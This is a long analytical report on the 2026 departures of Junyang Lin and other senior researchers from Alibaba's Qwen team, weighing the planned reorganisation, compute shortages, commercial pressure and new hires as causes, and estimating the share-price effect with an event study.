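Qwen lost its leader and, counting Hui, the heads of two important parts of its work, but most of the researchers apparently stayed. Reuters described Lin as the third senior person to leave Qwen in 2026, which is a better summary than the headlines about a team resigning.

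LatePost pointed out that Lin, Yu and Hui had all started their careers at Alibaba and helped to train the first Qwen models. They had worked together since 2022 and knew which methods the team had tried and why it had dropped some. A new manager can learn much of this from colleagues if enough of them stay.

### Departures after March

At least a few more people may have left to join Lin, who announced a start-up in August. *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (老编聊科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, says the start-up's investors were betting partly on a team that had come out of Qwen. It is unclear how many people were on that team or when they left Alibaba. Some could have left before March, or been among the unnamed researchers 36Kr mentioned.

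Two reports that more senior people were leaving drew firm denials. In June, rumours spread that Jingren Zhou had applied to resign, days after Alibaba made him its chief scientist. Alibaba called this "pure rumour" and said people were organising to spread it online, according to 钛媒体's *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*, an opinion column on a Chinese technology site. The columnist suspected the story had some truth, mainly because Alibaba took two days to deny it. The delay is weak evidence, since large companies are often slow to answer gossip.

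The second rumour was that Hao Zhou had left, which an online account called Top Huaren Kechuang She claimed in November. The Qwen team denied it on 27 November and said it would sue. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reports that the team pointed out that the account's article used the wrong Chinese character in his name. The team also complained that false claims about its staff had appeared repeatedly.

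These denials deserve more trust than Alibaba's general assurance in March. A claim that a named person still works at a company is easy to disprove, and Alibaba would be embarrassed if he joined a competitor a week later. The company also confirmed Lin's resignation within two days instead of denying it.

### The earlier waves

Recode China AI counts the March exits as the third wave of departures from Alibaba's AI research. The first came in 2022, when the DAMO Academy laid off around 30% of its staff under pressure to break even. Those who left around that time included Rong Jin, its associate dean, Luo Si, its head of language processing, and Hongxia Yang, who had led the work on M6. The heads of its self-driving, extended reality and City Brain projects went too. (City Brain used data to manage traffic and other city services.)

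That wave involved a far larger share of staff than the departures documented in March 2026. The company chose to shrink the institute to cut costs, whereas in 2026 Alibaba was trying to hire more AI researchers when some of its best ones left.

Chang Zhou's move to ByteDance belongs to the second wave, which Recode China AI dates to early 2025, but the other sources all put the move in 2024. He left Alibaba that July, according to the 钛媒体 column, and joined ByteDance in September or October, according to Tech Buzz China. Although much of the work on Qwen2.5 must have begun while he was at Alibaba, he had probably left by the time it came out in September 2024. This strengthens Lin's claim to have been in charge for that release.

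According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's website, Alibaba began arbitration against Chang Zhou over a non-compete agreement, which restricts an employee from working for a competitor after leaving. The column adds, without giving a source for either claim, that ByteDance paid compensation and that his departure reportedly had to do with difficulty getting compute inside Alibaba. If he did leave partly over compute, the shortage that the Qwen team complained about in March 2026 had already contributed to a departure almost two years earlier.

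Two of Qwen's senior people reportedly went to ByteDance, while Hui went to Meta. Both companies had large budgets and their own models to improve, and DIGITIMES Asia's *Alibaba Qwen talent exit highlights ByteDance's push in multimodal AI* links the latest hire to growing competition for researchers in China. Alibaba would probably have lost some Qwen staff to competitors even without a reorganisation, but competition explains individual moves better than it explains two resignations on one day.

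Qwen survived the loss of its technical lead in 2024. Lin was already a senior figure on the project when Chang Zhou left, and the team went on to release Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The succession was less clear in March 2026, because Lin and the head of post-training left together and the coding lead had already gone. Two employees told Osawa that Liu's appointment in September had made it clearer who was leading the team, after several rounds of reorganisation.

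## How was the Qwen team to be reorganised, and why did Lin object?

Tongyi Lab planned to divide the Qwen team by type of work and merge the parts with other Tongyi teams. Junyang Lin had run Qwen as a single team responsible for each model from raw data to release, and the plan would have left him with a smaller job.

Alibaba has not published the plan, so the details come from unnamed people who spoke to LatePost and 36Kr. Other reports add little confirmation, because City News Service and TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026) both cite LatePost, and Zhang's version closely matches LatePost's. But a plan clearly existed, because Alibaba's executives answered questions about it at the emergency meeting on 4 March, where they called it an expansion.

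Lin's objection is less certain. LatePost and 36Kr did not quote him on the plan. LatePost reported that the plan went against views he had held for at least a year and "likely" had something to do with his resignation. The AI-generated summary on Caixin's website is more direct and attributes the split to disagreements over strategy and the lab's structure.

### The two structures

| Work | Under Lin | Under the plan |
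|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Part of the Qwen team | Separate unit |
| Post-training | Part of the Qwen team | Separate unit |
| Understanding images | Part of the Qwen team | Separate unit |
| Generating images | Part of the Qwen team, alongside Wan | Separate unit, probably merged with Wan |
| Speech | Part of the Qwen team, alongside Bailing | Probably merged with Bailing |
| Coding | Part of the Qwen team | Not reported |
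| Infrastructure | Part of the Qwen team from mid-2025 | Not reported |

36Kr named both Wan and Bailing (also spelled Bailin) as teams that would absorb parts of Qwen, without saying which part would go where.

The two outlets also described the new units differently. 36Kr listed pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, according to KrASIA, while LatePost listed pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal work. Both lists mix stages of training with kinds of data, so the split was not purely functional. It is unclear how the units would have divided decisions. If one unit did the pre-training and another handled text, either could claim the right to choose the text that went into a new model. Perhaps the lab had not settled this by early March, or the sources knew only part of the plan.

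The reorganisation would have left Lin in charge of much less. He had been in charge of every stage of training, and since January he had also run the coding group himself. Post-training would go to Hao Zhou, who reported directly to Jingren Zhou, and image generation and speech would probably go to merged teams. Nobody has reported what Lin would have kept, though pre-training or text seems most likely. Recode China AI pointed out that leading "just one slice" of Qwen would also have reduced his access to chips.

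The reorganisation may have begun before Lin resigned. Geopolitechs' translation of LatePost's report describes the split as planned but says that his management scope "has been reduced".

### Lin's case for one team

LatePost reported that Lin had repeatedly argued for closer integration between the people working on pre-training, post-training and infrastructure. In public, Lin spoke mostly about models and training methods, but his talks and writing help to explain why he held this view.

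In *The Future of Qwen*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Lin (2025) said pre-training could still be improved a lot, because the team had not yet included some useful data and had not cleaned other data well enough. He also raised the possibility of using reinforcement learning, normally part of post-training, during pre-training. If that worked, two of the units in the lab's plan would be doing much the same job.

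He also spoke openly about how adding new abilities to a model could weaken its existing ones. Qwen2.5-Omni could process text, images, video and audio, but had become worse at language and agent tasks. In January 2026, Lin said models that combine vision and language often "get dumber", and that his team had finally made one roughly as capable as its 235-billion-parameter language model, according to ChinaTalk's transcript.

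A team responsible only for vision might accept a small loss in language ability to get a better score on its own tests. Lin was responsible for both, so he could decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Having one person make that decision mattered more once the team trained Qwen3.5 on text and visual data together.

Infrastructure is tied to post-training in a similar way. In his March 2026 essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin wrote that reinforcement learning becomes "a systems problem" once a model has to reason at length. His example was a coding agent that runs the programs it writes, leaving expensive chips idle while it waits for test results.

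Qwen3.5's training reduced such waits by using some chips to generate attempts and others to update the model. This affects the training because some attempts may come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated. The researchers who design the training method therefore need to understand the software, and the engineers who write the software need to know how much delay the method can tolerate.

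Lin told the January panel that he and Alibaba's chip team had barely understood each other in 2021, and he blamed this for the chance they missed. They might not have missed it if they had communicated better, even in separate teams.

### What Jingren Zhou thought

Jingren Zhou agreed with much of this. In an April 2025 interview with LatePost, translated in Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, he said the boundaries between pre-training, post-training and even inference (running the finished model) were blurring, and that integrating them might improve models. He also thought training and inference needed to be optimised together. That September he called the move from single-mode to multimodal models inevitable, according to GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud Chief Technology Officer Zhou Jingren* (2025).

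Jingren Zhou and Lin seem to have disagreed over who should coordinate the work. Zhou ran technology for the cloud business as well as the lab, and he told LatePost that the two couldn't be separated. From his position, it made sense to coordinate across all the lab's teams and the cloud platform beneath them. Lin wanted the coordination to happen inside the Qwen team and, according to the Caixin summary, more independence for its infrastructure.

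LatePost had already asked Jingren Zhou why Alibaba had moved its consumer AI products out of the cloud business when he had previously argued that research and products should be closer. He replied that this was "greater specialization" and that the two sides still worked together closely. He could have defended splitting the Qwen team in much the same way.

### One fault in two structures

To see what each structure would mean in practice, suppose researchers are using reinforcement learning to teach a coding model to fix faults in large software projects. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that pass the tests. The model improves on most projects but not on those with complicated build files, which tell a computer how to turn source code into a working program. The researchers read the failed attempts and find that the model misinterprets these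 files. They suspect that a filter removed most such files from the pre-training data because they looked like junk.

More reinforcement learning probably won't solve this. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)⁸

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 0.8%. When all eight fail the tests, training has no successful attempt to favour, so the model learns almost nothing. It first needs more build files in pre-training.

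In Lin's team, the coding group could have traced the problem to its source. Until January, its head, Binyuan Hui, covered both stages of training for agents. His group could change the filter, train a small model on the new data and see whether it did better. Such small trials were routine at Qwen. Lin said that its 1.8-billion-parameter model was originally built for internal experiments, because the team lacked the resources to run all of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. If the trial worked, Lin could include the new data in the next large run and have the infrastructure group schedule chip time for it.

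Under the lab's plan, the post-training unit would find the fault, but the pre-training unit would control the filter. The post-training researchers would have to persuade their colleagues that the fault came from the data and not from their own training method. The pre-training unit would have to weigh their request against others from people working on text, images and speech. If the two units disagreed, the decision could go up to Jingren Zhou, who also had a cloud business to consider.

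That would probably be slower, but the result might be more useful. A central pre-training unit could apply the corrected filter to every model it trained, even those whose developers hadn't noticed the problem. In the old structure, a team outside Qwen might never have heard about it. The lab could have reduced the delay by placing pre-training researchers in the coding group or agreeing on a quick way to test such requests. Nobody has reported whether the plan included such measures.

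The disadvantage is therefore greatest for work that repeatedly passes back and forth between stages. Coding agents are an example, and they were becoming one of the most valuable uses of large models.

### Why the lab might want a split

By early 2026, the Qwen team was doing work that other Alibaba teams already did. It made image generators, as the Wan team did, and speech models, as the Bailing team did. It was also developing models that control robots using camera images and spoken or written instructions, while another Tongyi Lab team, led by Zhuhong Xu, worked on something similar. Its new infrastructure group had taken over work from PAI, Alibaba Cloud's AI platform.

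This was a lot of duplication for a lab with only a few hundred people working on models. ByteDance's model division, Seed, reportedly had close to 2,000. Two teams building image generators each need chips and have to collect pictures, write captions and design tests. Merging them could free researchers for other work or produce one stronger model.

Shared infrastructure also has benefits. In *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale*, Jingren Zhou lists problems that arise with almost any large model, such as dividing calculations among many machines and recovering when equipment fails. A good solution for Qwen should therefore help Wan as well.

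The Qwen team had a reasonable answer to this. Several members told 36Kr that poor infrastructure support had long slowed their work. PAI had to serve several teams at once, and a shared service is only worthwhile if it meets its users' needs. If Lin built his own infrastructure group because the shared one was inadequate, moving his engineers elsewhere could bring the problem back.

Specialists in a central unit could also work on every model. A reinforcement learning specialist, for example, might improve both a speech model and a coding model, but would have less reason to work on both as a member of the Qwen team.

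Lin's own experience partly supports specialisation. In his March essay, he admitted that his team "did not get everything right" when it combined quick answers and long reasoning in Qwen3. He wrote that a combined model tends to be mediocre at both unless its data is chosen carefully, and that separate models let teams deal with the problems of each mode "more cleanly". He was writing about models, but a department with a single aim has the same advantage.

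The reorganisation was also about control. LatePost wrote that Qwen had come to resemble a "full-stack AI lab", able to do everything for itself. But it was one of several teams in a laboratory headed by Jingren Zhou, and some of the others were now competing with it. Zhou was responsible for all of them, so he had good reason to decide who did what. Alibaba was also relying heavily on Lin, who was 32, and had no permanent successor ready when he resigned.

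None of this explains why the lab chose such a drastic solution. LatePost observed that companies usually reorganise research after a clear setback, but Qwen had a good reputation and high morale. Duplicated image work is a weak reason to split up Qwen's language model team, because the lab could have merged the competing image and speech groups without separating pre-training from post-training for the language models.

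### The merger that failed

Lin had favoured some mergers. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr that from 2025 he had been trying to bring together the people working on language, images, video and code, because he thought this would make training more efficient. At one point, the Qwen team proposed merging with Wan. The merger didn't happen, and the Qwen team built its own image generator, Qwen-Image.

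The proposal had a technical reason, since Qwen had models that understood images and Wan had experience creating them. In his 2025 talk, Lin spoke of combining the two abilities in one system and cited the image generation in OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example.

Nobody has reported who rejected the merger or why. Wan's researchers may have wanted to stay independent, or Jingren Zhou may have thought the Qwen team was large enough. It is also unclear who would have led the combined team. If Lin was to lead it, the merger would have increased his authority, and people in other teams could fairly have seen it as a takeover.

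The failed merger makes the duplication in image generation look less like carelessness on Lin's part, because he had proposed a way to end it. His proposal and the plan the lab later chose would both have brought Qwen's image researchers together with Wan's, but only the lab's plan would have separated Qwen's image researchers from the people working on language and code.

It also makes his motives harder to judge. He had argued for closer integration well before the plan became public, which suggests he believed in it. But every version he is known to have supported left his team at least as large as before, so it is impossible to separate his technical views from his interest in keeping control.

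### ByteDance and Tencent

Alibaba's two main Chinese rivals had chosen different structures. ByteDance organised work on its main Doubao models around pre-training and post-training, much as Tongyi Lab planned to. The Caixin summary describes this kind of separation as the trend in the market. But ByteDance also ran what LatePost called a "horse-race" system within Seed, in which several teams worked on the same problem with the same kind of data, so it accepted some of the duplication that Tongyi Lab wanted to remove.

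ByteDance didn't divide its teams strictly either. Bowen Yu's reported new job there suggests that at least one team organised around one type of data had its own post-training group.

After changes in 2025, Tencent put both model training and infrastructure under Shunyu Yao, who had appeared with Lin on the January panel. LatePost described the new structure as more integrated than before. It was closer to Lin's arrangement than to the one Alibaba was planning.

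Neither example settles the argument. Doubao was China's most popular chatbot, but ByteDance also had far more people than Alibaba and a huge audience for its other products. ByteDance's methods might not suit a team of about 100, which is hard to divide into several competing groups. Tencent's new structure was too new to judge by its results.

TMTPost's *Alibaba Aims to Become a "Token Factory" in the AI Agent Era* was harsher about Qwen. It contrasted ByteDance, which had quickly turned its models into products, with Alibaba's "technical prodigies", who were still worrying about their lab's independence. This is unfair to Lin's team, which had released hundreds of models and did not run the Qwen app.

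In January, Yao said that consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Doubao still benefited when the same company developed the model and the product closely together. He was less sure about business software, where one company could build a good product on another's model. The Qwen app belonged to a different Alibaba business group from the model team, and there is no sign that the lab's plan would have changed that. If Alibaba's main worry was that Doubao was ahead, dividing up the Qwen team was an indirect way to deal with it.

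### Research on team structure

Research on other kinds of engineering gives Lin some support. In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organisations tend to design systems that copy their own lines of communication. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested a related idea in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), using data from Windows Vista. They found that measures of how Microsoft had organised its engineers were better than measures of the code at predicting which components would fail.

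Separate teams can build good software if they agree on how their parts connect. This is harder with a language model because text, images and code all affect the same parameters. A change made for one purpose can affect others, as Lin's team found with Qwen2.5-Omni. Close communication is therefore especially valuable, though it may not require everyone to have the same manager.

There is also evidence for a compromise. In *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix* (1985), Katz and Allen studied 86 research and development teams whose members answered to both a project manager and the head of a specialist department. Teams did best when the project manager had more influence within the organisation and the department head had more influence over technical details. For Qwen, that might have meant a leader with authority over each model, supported by specialists who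 also worked for other teams.

These studies are old and none covered an AI laboratory, but they fit the rest of the evidence fairly well. Lin had a strong case for keeping pre-training, post-training and the infrastructure for language and coding models under one leader. His case for separate speech and robotics projects was much weaker, and the lab was right to want less duplication there.

Alibaba still didn't fully separate the stages of training after Lin left. According to 凤凰网's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), Dayiheng Liu covered pre-training, post-training and coding in the months that followed.

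## Did scarce compute, commercial pressure or a new hire drive the exits?

Junyang Lin does not seem to have said publicly why he resigned. He gave no reason in his post on X, and his essay later that month was about how to train models. The most direct explanation comes from a China Daily article, *Sources* (Cheng, 2026). An unnamed person told the newspaper that Alibaba had changed Lin's role while expanding its foundation model team, and that he declined the change and chose to resign.

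That points to the reorganisation. Reporters also heard about a shortage of chips and staff, doubts about how much Qwen earned, and tension over the arrival of Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind. Most of these problems were real, but it is much harder to show that any of them made someone leave.

### Chips and staff

At the emergency meeting on 4 March, employees asked why outside customers, including start-ups building their own large models, could easily buy computing capacity from Alibaba Cloud while the Qwen team did not have enough. They also complained about limits on hiring. Jingren Zhou replied that resources were tight and that the difference in treatment had "a variety of historical reasons", according to Geopolitechs. He said the company was working on a broader plan but gave no details.

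He didn't explain the historical reasons either. One was probably that Alibaba earns revenue when it rents chips to a start-up, while the same chips are a cost when its own researchers use them. Outside customers may also have contracts that guarantee them capacity, in which case internal teams would be the first to run short. Jingren Zhou was both chief technology officer of the cloud business and head of the lab, so he had duties on both sides of this conflict.

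His admission makes the compute shortage one of the best-supported facts about the departures. But Qwen insiders had told 36Kr before March that limited computing capacity was slowing their work, and the team had produced its most successful models under those conditions. Because the shortage had lasted for years, it can't explain on its own why Lin resigned on 3 March.

The shortage of chips for research may have been getting worse, though. Recode China AI noted that Alibaba's push to expand the Qwen app would use chips that researchers could otherwise have had. Suppose a company splits a fixed number of chips evenly between serving customers and research. If serving customers then takes three-quarters, research loses half its chips. Alibaba's February promotion was large enough to have had some effect like this. However, Alibaba has not published how it divided its chips, and the newsletter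 was reasoning from the general situation, not reporting a cut.

The newsletter also compared Lin with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and said Sutskever had left because he couldn't get enough compute. The comparison is weak. Sutskever had taken part in the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman, so compute was at most one of his reasons for leaving.

ByteDance's Seed division, which has nearly 2,000 people, is responsible for the company's foundation models in general, so the fairer comparison is with the whole of Tongyi Lab, not the Qwen team alone. KrASIA counts a "few hundred" people at Tongyi Lab. If that means 300 to 500, ByteDance had four to seven times as many, a smaller gap than with Qwen alone but still a big advantage.

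Some of the strain on the Qwen team also came from choices that Lin had made or supported. The team had released more than 400 open models since 2023 while trying to keep its largest models competitive with the best in the world. In October 2025 Lin announced another group within Qwen, to work on robots, according to Taibo's *Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model, has stepped down* (2026).

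Alibaba's answer to the complaints was the reorganisation, which Fang Jiang told staff was "meant to bring in more talent and provide more resources". Even if it had brought more people and chips, it would also have reduced Lin's role.

Lin complained in January that delivery work used up most of Chinese labs' compute, but no published account says he gave the shortage as a reason for resigning.

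### Doubts about what Qwen earned

According to LatePost, some people at Alibaba worried that free models would reduce sales of access to Qwen. Zhang attributes the same concern to analysts. Qwen3.5 made the problem worse because Alibaba was now giving away a model it considered equal to the closed Qwen3-Max.

Alibaba also had reasons to be impatient for sales. ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.2% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025 and Alibaba Cloud had 27%, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026). Lu also notes that Qwen was missing from OpenRouter's five most-used models in the week of 16 February. Qwen3.5 had little time to make the list, since it came out on the first day of that week, but its predecessors hadn't made it either.

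Alibaba also trailed in consumer apps. *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (Li, 2026) reports QuestMobile's estimate that Doubao reached 145 million daily users at its holiday peak, about twice the Qwen app's best figure. LatePost concluded that Alibaba's expensive promotion had not significantly narrowed the gap. Lin's team didn't run the app, but its disappointing results could have made executives more critical of the models behind it.

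According to LatePost's sources, some executives were not fully satisfied with Qwen3.5 and called it a "half-finished product". LatePost didn't name them or report what they thought was missing.

They may have meant that only the largest model was ready on Lunar New Year's Eve. That complaint would have been out of date by 2 March, when the team released the last of the eight open models. Or they may have meant the quality of the flagship, which scored below two Chinese competitors and often made up answers. That would have been a more serious criticism of Lin. Neither reading suggests that his job was in danger, and the insider who spoke to Lu counted the release of Qwen3.5 in his favour.

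Online rumours claimed that Alibaba planned to give the model team commercial targets tied to user numbers. Alibaba denied any such plan on 5 March, Cheng reported. Late that day, it told Li that it had never assessed the team on commercial measures such as daily active users.

They are fairly convincing. Daily users would be a strange measure for a team that didn't run the app, and none of the published reports supports the rumour with a document or a named witness. The rumour may have started with the same confusion between the models and the app that affected the first news reports.

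But a team can be under commercial pressure without a formal target. Alibaba described Qwen's goal as pushing "the limits of model intelligence", which doesn't explain how managers judged the team's work. Recode China AI guessed that managers had once looked at downloads and derivative models, and now expected Qwen to help sell cloud services and support consumer apps.

Some evidence supports this broader kind of pressure. Employees told 36Kr that Alibaba's fast-changing AI strategy had moved away from the model team's priorities. The AI-generated summary on Caixin's website also describes a shift towards finished products and industry-specific applications, which was sometimes at odds with basic research. Yangqing Jia, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, thought it would be unusual if there had been no friction between open source and business, though he called this "pure speculation".

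A source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu that free models help the company sell computing power, much the same defence Joe Tsai had offered in February. On this view, weak sales of access to the models didn't make Qwen a failure, although the cloud figures suggest the plan was not yet working as well as Alibaba had hoped.

The reorganisation also had little to do with sales. The lab planned to regroup researchers by type of work, and nobody has reported that it meant to bring them closer to customers. Commercial disappointment may have made executives less willing to accommodate Lin, but the published evidence shows no closer link to the decision to change his job.

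### Who was Hao Zhou?

Hao Zhou studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and completed a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2019. According to his LinkedIn profile, he then spent three years at Meta and about four at Google DeepMind. He worked on Google's first Gemini model and led multi-step reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.0.

In this kind of training, the model learns from tasks that take several actions, such as searching for a document, reading it, running a calculation and then writing an answer. Often only the final answer receives a score, so the training method has to determine which earlier actions helped. Qwen had a clear use for this experience because Qwen3.5's post-training had relied heavily on such tasks.

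He joined Alibaba in January 2026, about two months before Lin resigned. KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen* wrongly says that he was hired after Lin left. A Qwen insider told 36Kr that he worked briefly at Quark, the AI assistant run by Alibaba's consumer business, before moving to Tongyi Lab. Recode China AI says Jingren Zhou recruited him personally.

Reports disagreed about what he was there to do:

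| Source | Hao Zhou's expected role |
|---|---|
| Willison | In charge of Qwen, though Willison had not confirmed this |
| LatePost, in Geopolitechs | Head of post-training, in place of Bowen Yu |
| 36Kr, in KrASIA | Probably head of post-training, but still under discussion on 4 March |

36Kr's account is the most cautious and best fits later events. Hao Zhou became head of post-training and still held that job in late November, according to TechNode. Dayiheng Liu, not Zhou, took over leadership of the Qwen models, as Osawa reported.

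There is no good evidence that Alibaba considered the new hire for Lin's job and then changed its mind after the protests, though it could have. His short stay at Quark also makes it a little less likely that the company had hired him to run Qwen.

Even the smaller job would have taken control of post-training from Lin and given it to someone at his own level, since Hao Zhou and Lin both reported to Jingren Zhou. Recode China AI reports that Lin did not accept this arrangement easily. China Daily's source similarly said that Alibaba changed Lin's role as part of an effort to bring in more senior researchers. The new hire and the reorganisation are hard to separate as causes, because Hao Zhou's appointment was one of the ways the lab would divide up Lin's team.

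Hao Zhou's appointment may explain Yu's departure better than Lin's. If the lab wanted Zhou to run post-training, Yu was about to lose that job or share it. But Yu may have decided to leave first, and the lab may have been preparing a successor. Chinese media reported his move to ByteDance only eight days after he resigned, which suggests he had been talking to the company beforehand. None of the published reports gives his own reasons.

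Binyuan Hui left in the month that Hao Zhou arrived, so Hui was probably not reacting to a change that the lab was still discussing in March.

### The internal competition story

Lu's insider linked Lin's exit to a "racehorse" system at Alibaba, similar to the one at ByteDance. The insider said Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University. Hoi joined one of Alibaba's consumer units as chief scientist in February 2025 and moved to Tongyi Lab that September to work on multimodal interaction. Like Lin, he reported to Jingren Zhou. The insider thought Hao Zhou would be the next competitor.

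If this is true, Lin had more reason to see a new colleague at his own level as a threat. But the same insider said that Hoi's results had been disappointing, while Lin's team had delivered Qwen3.5. Lin was apparently ahead, so the competition alone doesn't explain his departure well.

The story also fits badly with the planned reorganisation. A racehorse system needs complete teams that can each build a model, but the lab wanted to separate the stages of training and merge groups that did similar work. The lab may have been moving from one system to the other. Only one source describes the rivalry, so I would treat it as possible background rather than as the cause.

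### Did Lin leave voluntarily?

The main evidence that he didn't is Chen Cheng's post on X. Taibo describes Chen as a maintainer of ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, and says Chen and Lin had worked together on the release of the small models on 2 March. So Chen was close enough to know something. But the post gave no details, and a shocked colleague who knew how much Lin cared about Qwen could have written it without inside knowledge.

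However, 36Kr confirmed that Lin submitted his resignation himself. LatePost also reported surprise within Alibaba, which is hard to explain if the company had decided to get rid of him.

China Daily's source adds that Lin had turned down a changed role. The source probably had ties to Alibaba's management, because the article describes the changes as an expansion, as executives did at the emergency meeting. China Daily is also a state newspaper, and it presented the account as an answer to talk of wider turmoil. Still, the source conceded that a decision by Alibaba had led to the resignation, which is not especially flattering to the company.

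Lin most likely left by choice, in the sense that he could have stayed in a smaller job. Alibaba was surprised when he left, which makes it less likely that managers offered him that job hoping he would refuse it.

Having other options made it easier for Lin to leave. LatePost reported that several investors and large companies had already contacted him, some hoping he would start a company and others offering him a job. An AI executive at ByteDance told 36Kr that Lin was "at least a USD 100 million talent". None of the reports says that he had accepted an offer before he resigned. Taibo also mentions speculation that Elon Musk had tried to recruit him, but the only evidence is Musk's compliment about the small models.

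Competitors had been hiring from Tongyi Lab for some time. Taibo lists three other senior people who left in 2025: speech head Zhijie Yan, who went to JD; Liefeng Bo, who ran applied vision and reportedly went to Tencent; and Fei Huang, a former head of language processing. All three left before Hao Zhou arrived and before the Qwen app's holiday promotion. Demand for experienced researchers made it easier for anyone at the lab to leave, but it was just as strong in the months before Lin left.

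### Ranking the explanations

Alibaba's decision to reduce Lin's role is the best-supported explanation for his resignation, because it is the only one for which a source describes both what Alibaba did and how Lin responded. The shortage of chips and staff is equally well documented, but there is less evidence that it led him to resign. Lin's pessimistic remarks in January are among the weakest explanations, since even Recode China AI, which raised them, doubted that they directly caused his exit.

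| Rank | Explanation | Evidence that it existed | Evidence that it led Lin to resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A smaller role after the reorganisation | Strong: executives answered questions about the changes | Moderate: China Daily's source said so, and LatePost thought it likely |
| 2 | Hao Zhou's arrival | Strong: he had joined, and staff asked about him | Moderate to weak: Recode China AI reported tension, without naming a source |
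| 3 | Too few chips and staff | Strong: Jingren Zhou admitted it | Weak: commentators inferred it |
| 4 | Pressure to earn more from Qwen | Moderate: several unnamed people described it | Weak: commentators inferred it |
| 5 | Competition with Steven Hoi | Weak: one unnamed person | Weak: the same person |
| 6 | Offers from outside | Moderate: LatePost reported them | None reported |
| 7 | The January remarks | Strong: he made them in public | Very weak: one newsletter's guess about the reaction |
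| 8 | Targets for daily users | Very weak: rumours that Alibaba denied | None reported |

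## How much of the fall in Alibaba's shares was due to the resignations?

The resignations probably caused less than half of the fall, and possibly none of it. On the afternoon of 4 March 2026, about half a day after Junyang Lin announced his resignation, Alibaba's shares were down 4% in Hong Kong. The whole market was down 2.8% because of the war in Iran, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. ABC.AZ (2026), a business news site in Azerbaijan, reported a larger fall of 5.1%, to HK$127.90. It gave Lin's resignation as the cause and did not mention the war.

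### Share prices before and after the announcement

Alibaba's shares trade in both Hong Kong and New York. Each New York share represents eight ordinary shares, according to Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*. Dividing a New York price by eight and multiplying by 7.8, the approximate number of Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, gives the equivalent Hong Kong price.

The New York prices below for February come from Trading Economics' *Alibaba Stock Price Hits 24-week Low* (2026). Those for 3 and 4 March come from Lahiri's *Alibaba Shock* (2026), and those for 6 and 9 March come from a later article by Lahiri. The Hong Kong prices for 19 and 20 March come from AASTOCKS, a financial data site. Prices marked "about" are calculated from a percentage change.

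| Date | Market | Price | In Hong Kong dollars per ordinary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | New York | $145.46 | 141.8 |
| 3 March, close | Hong Kong | about HK$134.80 | 134.8 |
| 3 March, close | New York | about $135.59 | 132.2 |
| 4 March, ABC.AZ's figure | Hong Kong | HK$127.90 | 127.9 |
| 4 March, afternoon | Hong Kong | about HK$129.40 | 129.4 |
| 4 March, before opening | New York | $135.40 | 132.0 |
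| 6 March, close | New York | about $130.80 | 127.5 |
| 9 March, midday | New York | $131.41 | 128.1 |
| 19 March, close | Hong Kong | about HK$132.00 | 132.0 |
| 20 March, close | Hong Kong | about HK$123.70 | 123.7 |

Alibaba's shares were already falling before Lin's post. By 27 February they had lost 9.9% in four weeks and were at their lowest since September. They had lost roughly another 5% by the close in Hong Kong on 3 March, eight hours before he posted. By then the war was hurting the whole market. Hong Kong's main index, the Hang Seng, fell 1.1% that day and its technology index fell 2.3%, according to RTHK's *HK continues to feel war heat as Kospi plunges* (2026).

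### Separating company news from market news

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They first work out how much the share would normally have moved, given what the market did that day. They subtract this from the actual movement, and what remains is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's return on the day and Rₘ is the market's. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. A share with a beta of 1.3 tends to fall 1.3% when the market falls 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of daily prices before the event.

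Even a share that beats the market by 25% a year has an alpha of only about 0.1% a day, so it is reasonable to set alpha to zero for a one-day move.

Hong Kong is the better market for this calculation because it was closed when Lin posted at 00:11. The change in share price from the close on 3 March to the afternoon of 4 March therefore includes the whole reaction. In New York, the post appeared during trading on 3 March, so that day's return covers trading both before and after the news.

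With Reuters' figures and a beta of 1, the calculation is:

−4.0 − (0 + 1 × −2.8) = −1.2 percentage points

With a beta of 1.3, the market alone would have pushed Alibaba down by 3.64%, which leaves only 0.36 points for everything else.

Converting these results into money requires Alibaba's market value before the fall. Google Finance's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd* put it at $358.06 billion on 26 December, when a New York share cost $150.06. That implies about 19.1 billion ordinary shares. At the 3 March closing price of HK$134.80 a share, the company was worth about HK$2.57 trillion ($330 billion). The number of shares may have changed a little between those dates, but not by enough to matter here.

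| Beta | Fall expected from the market | Fall left over | Value of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 2.2% | 1.8 points | HK$46 billion |
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.2 points | HK$31 billion |
| 1.3 | 3.6% | 0.4 points | HK$9 billion |
| 1.43 | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |

The 4% fall was worth about HK$103 billion ($13 billion). Lin's resignation can explain at most HK$31 billion ($4 billion) of that with a beta of 1, and at most HK$9 billion ($1.2 billion) with a beta of 1.3.

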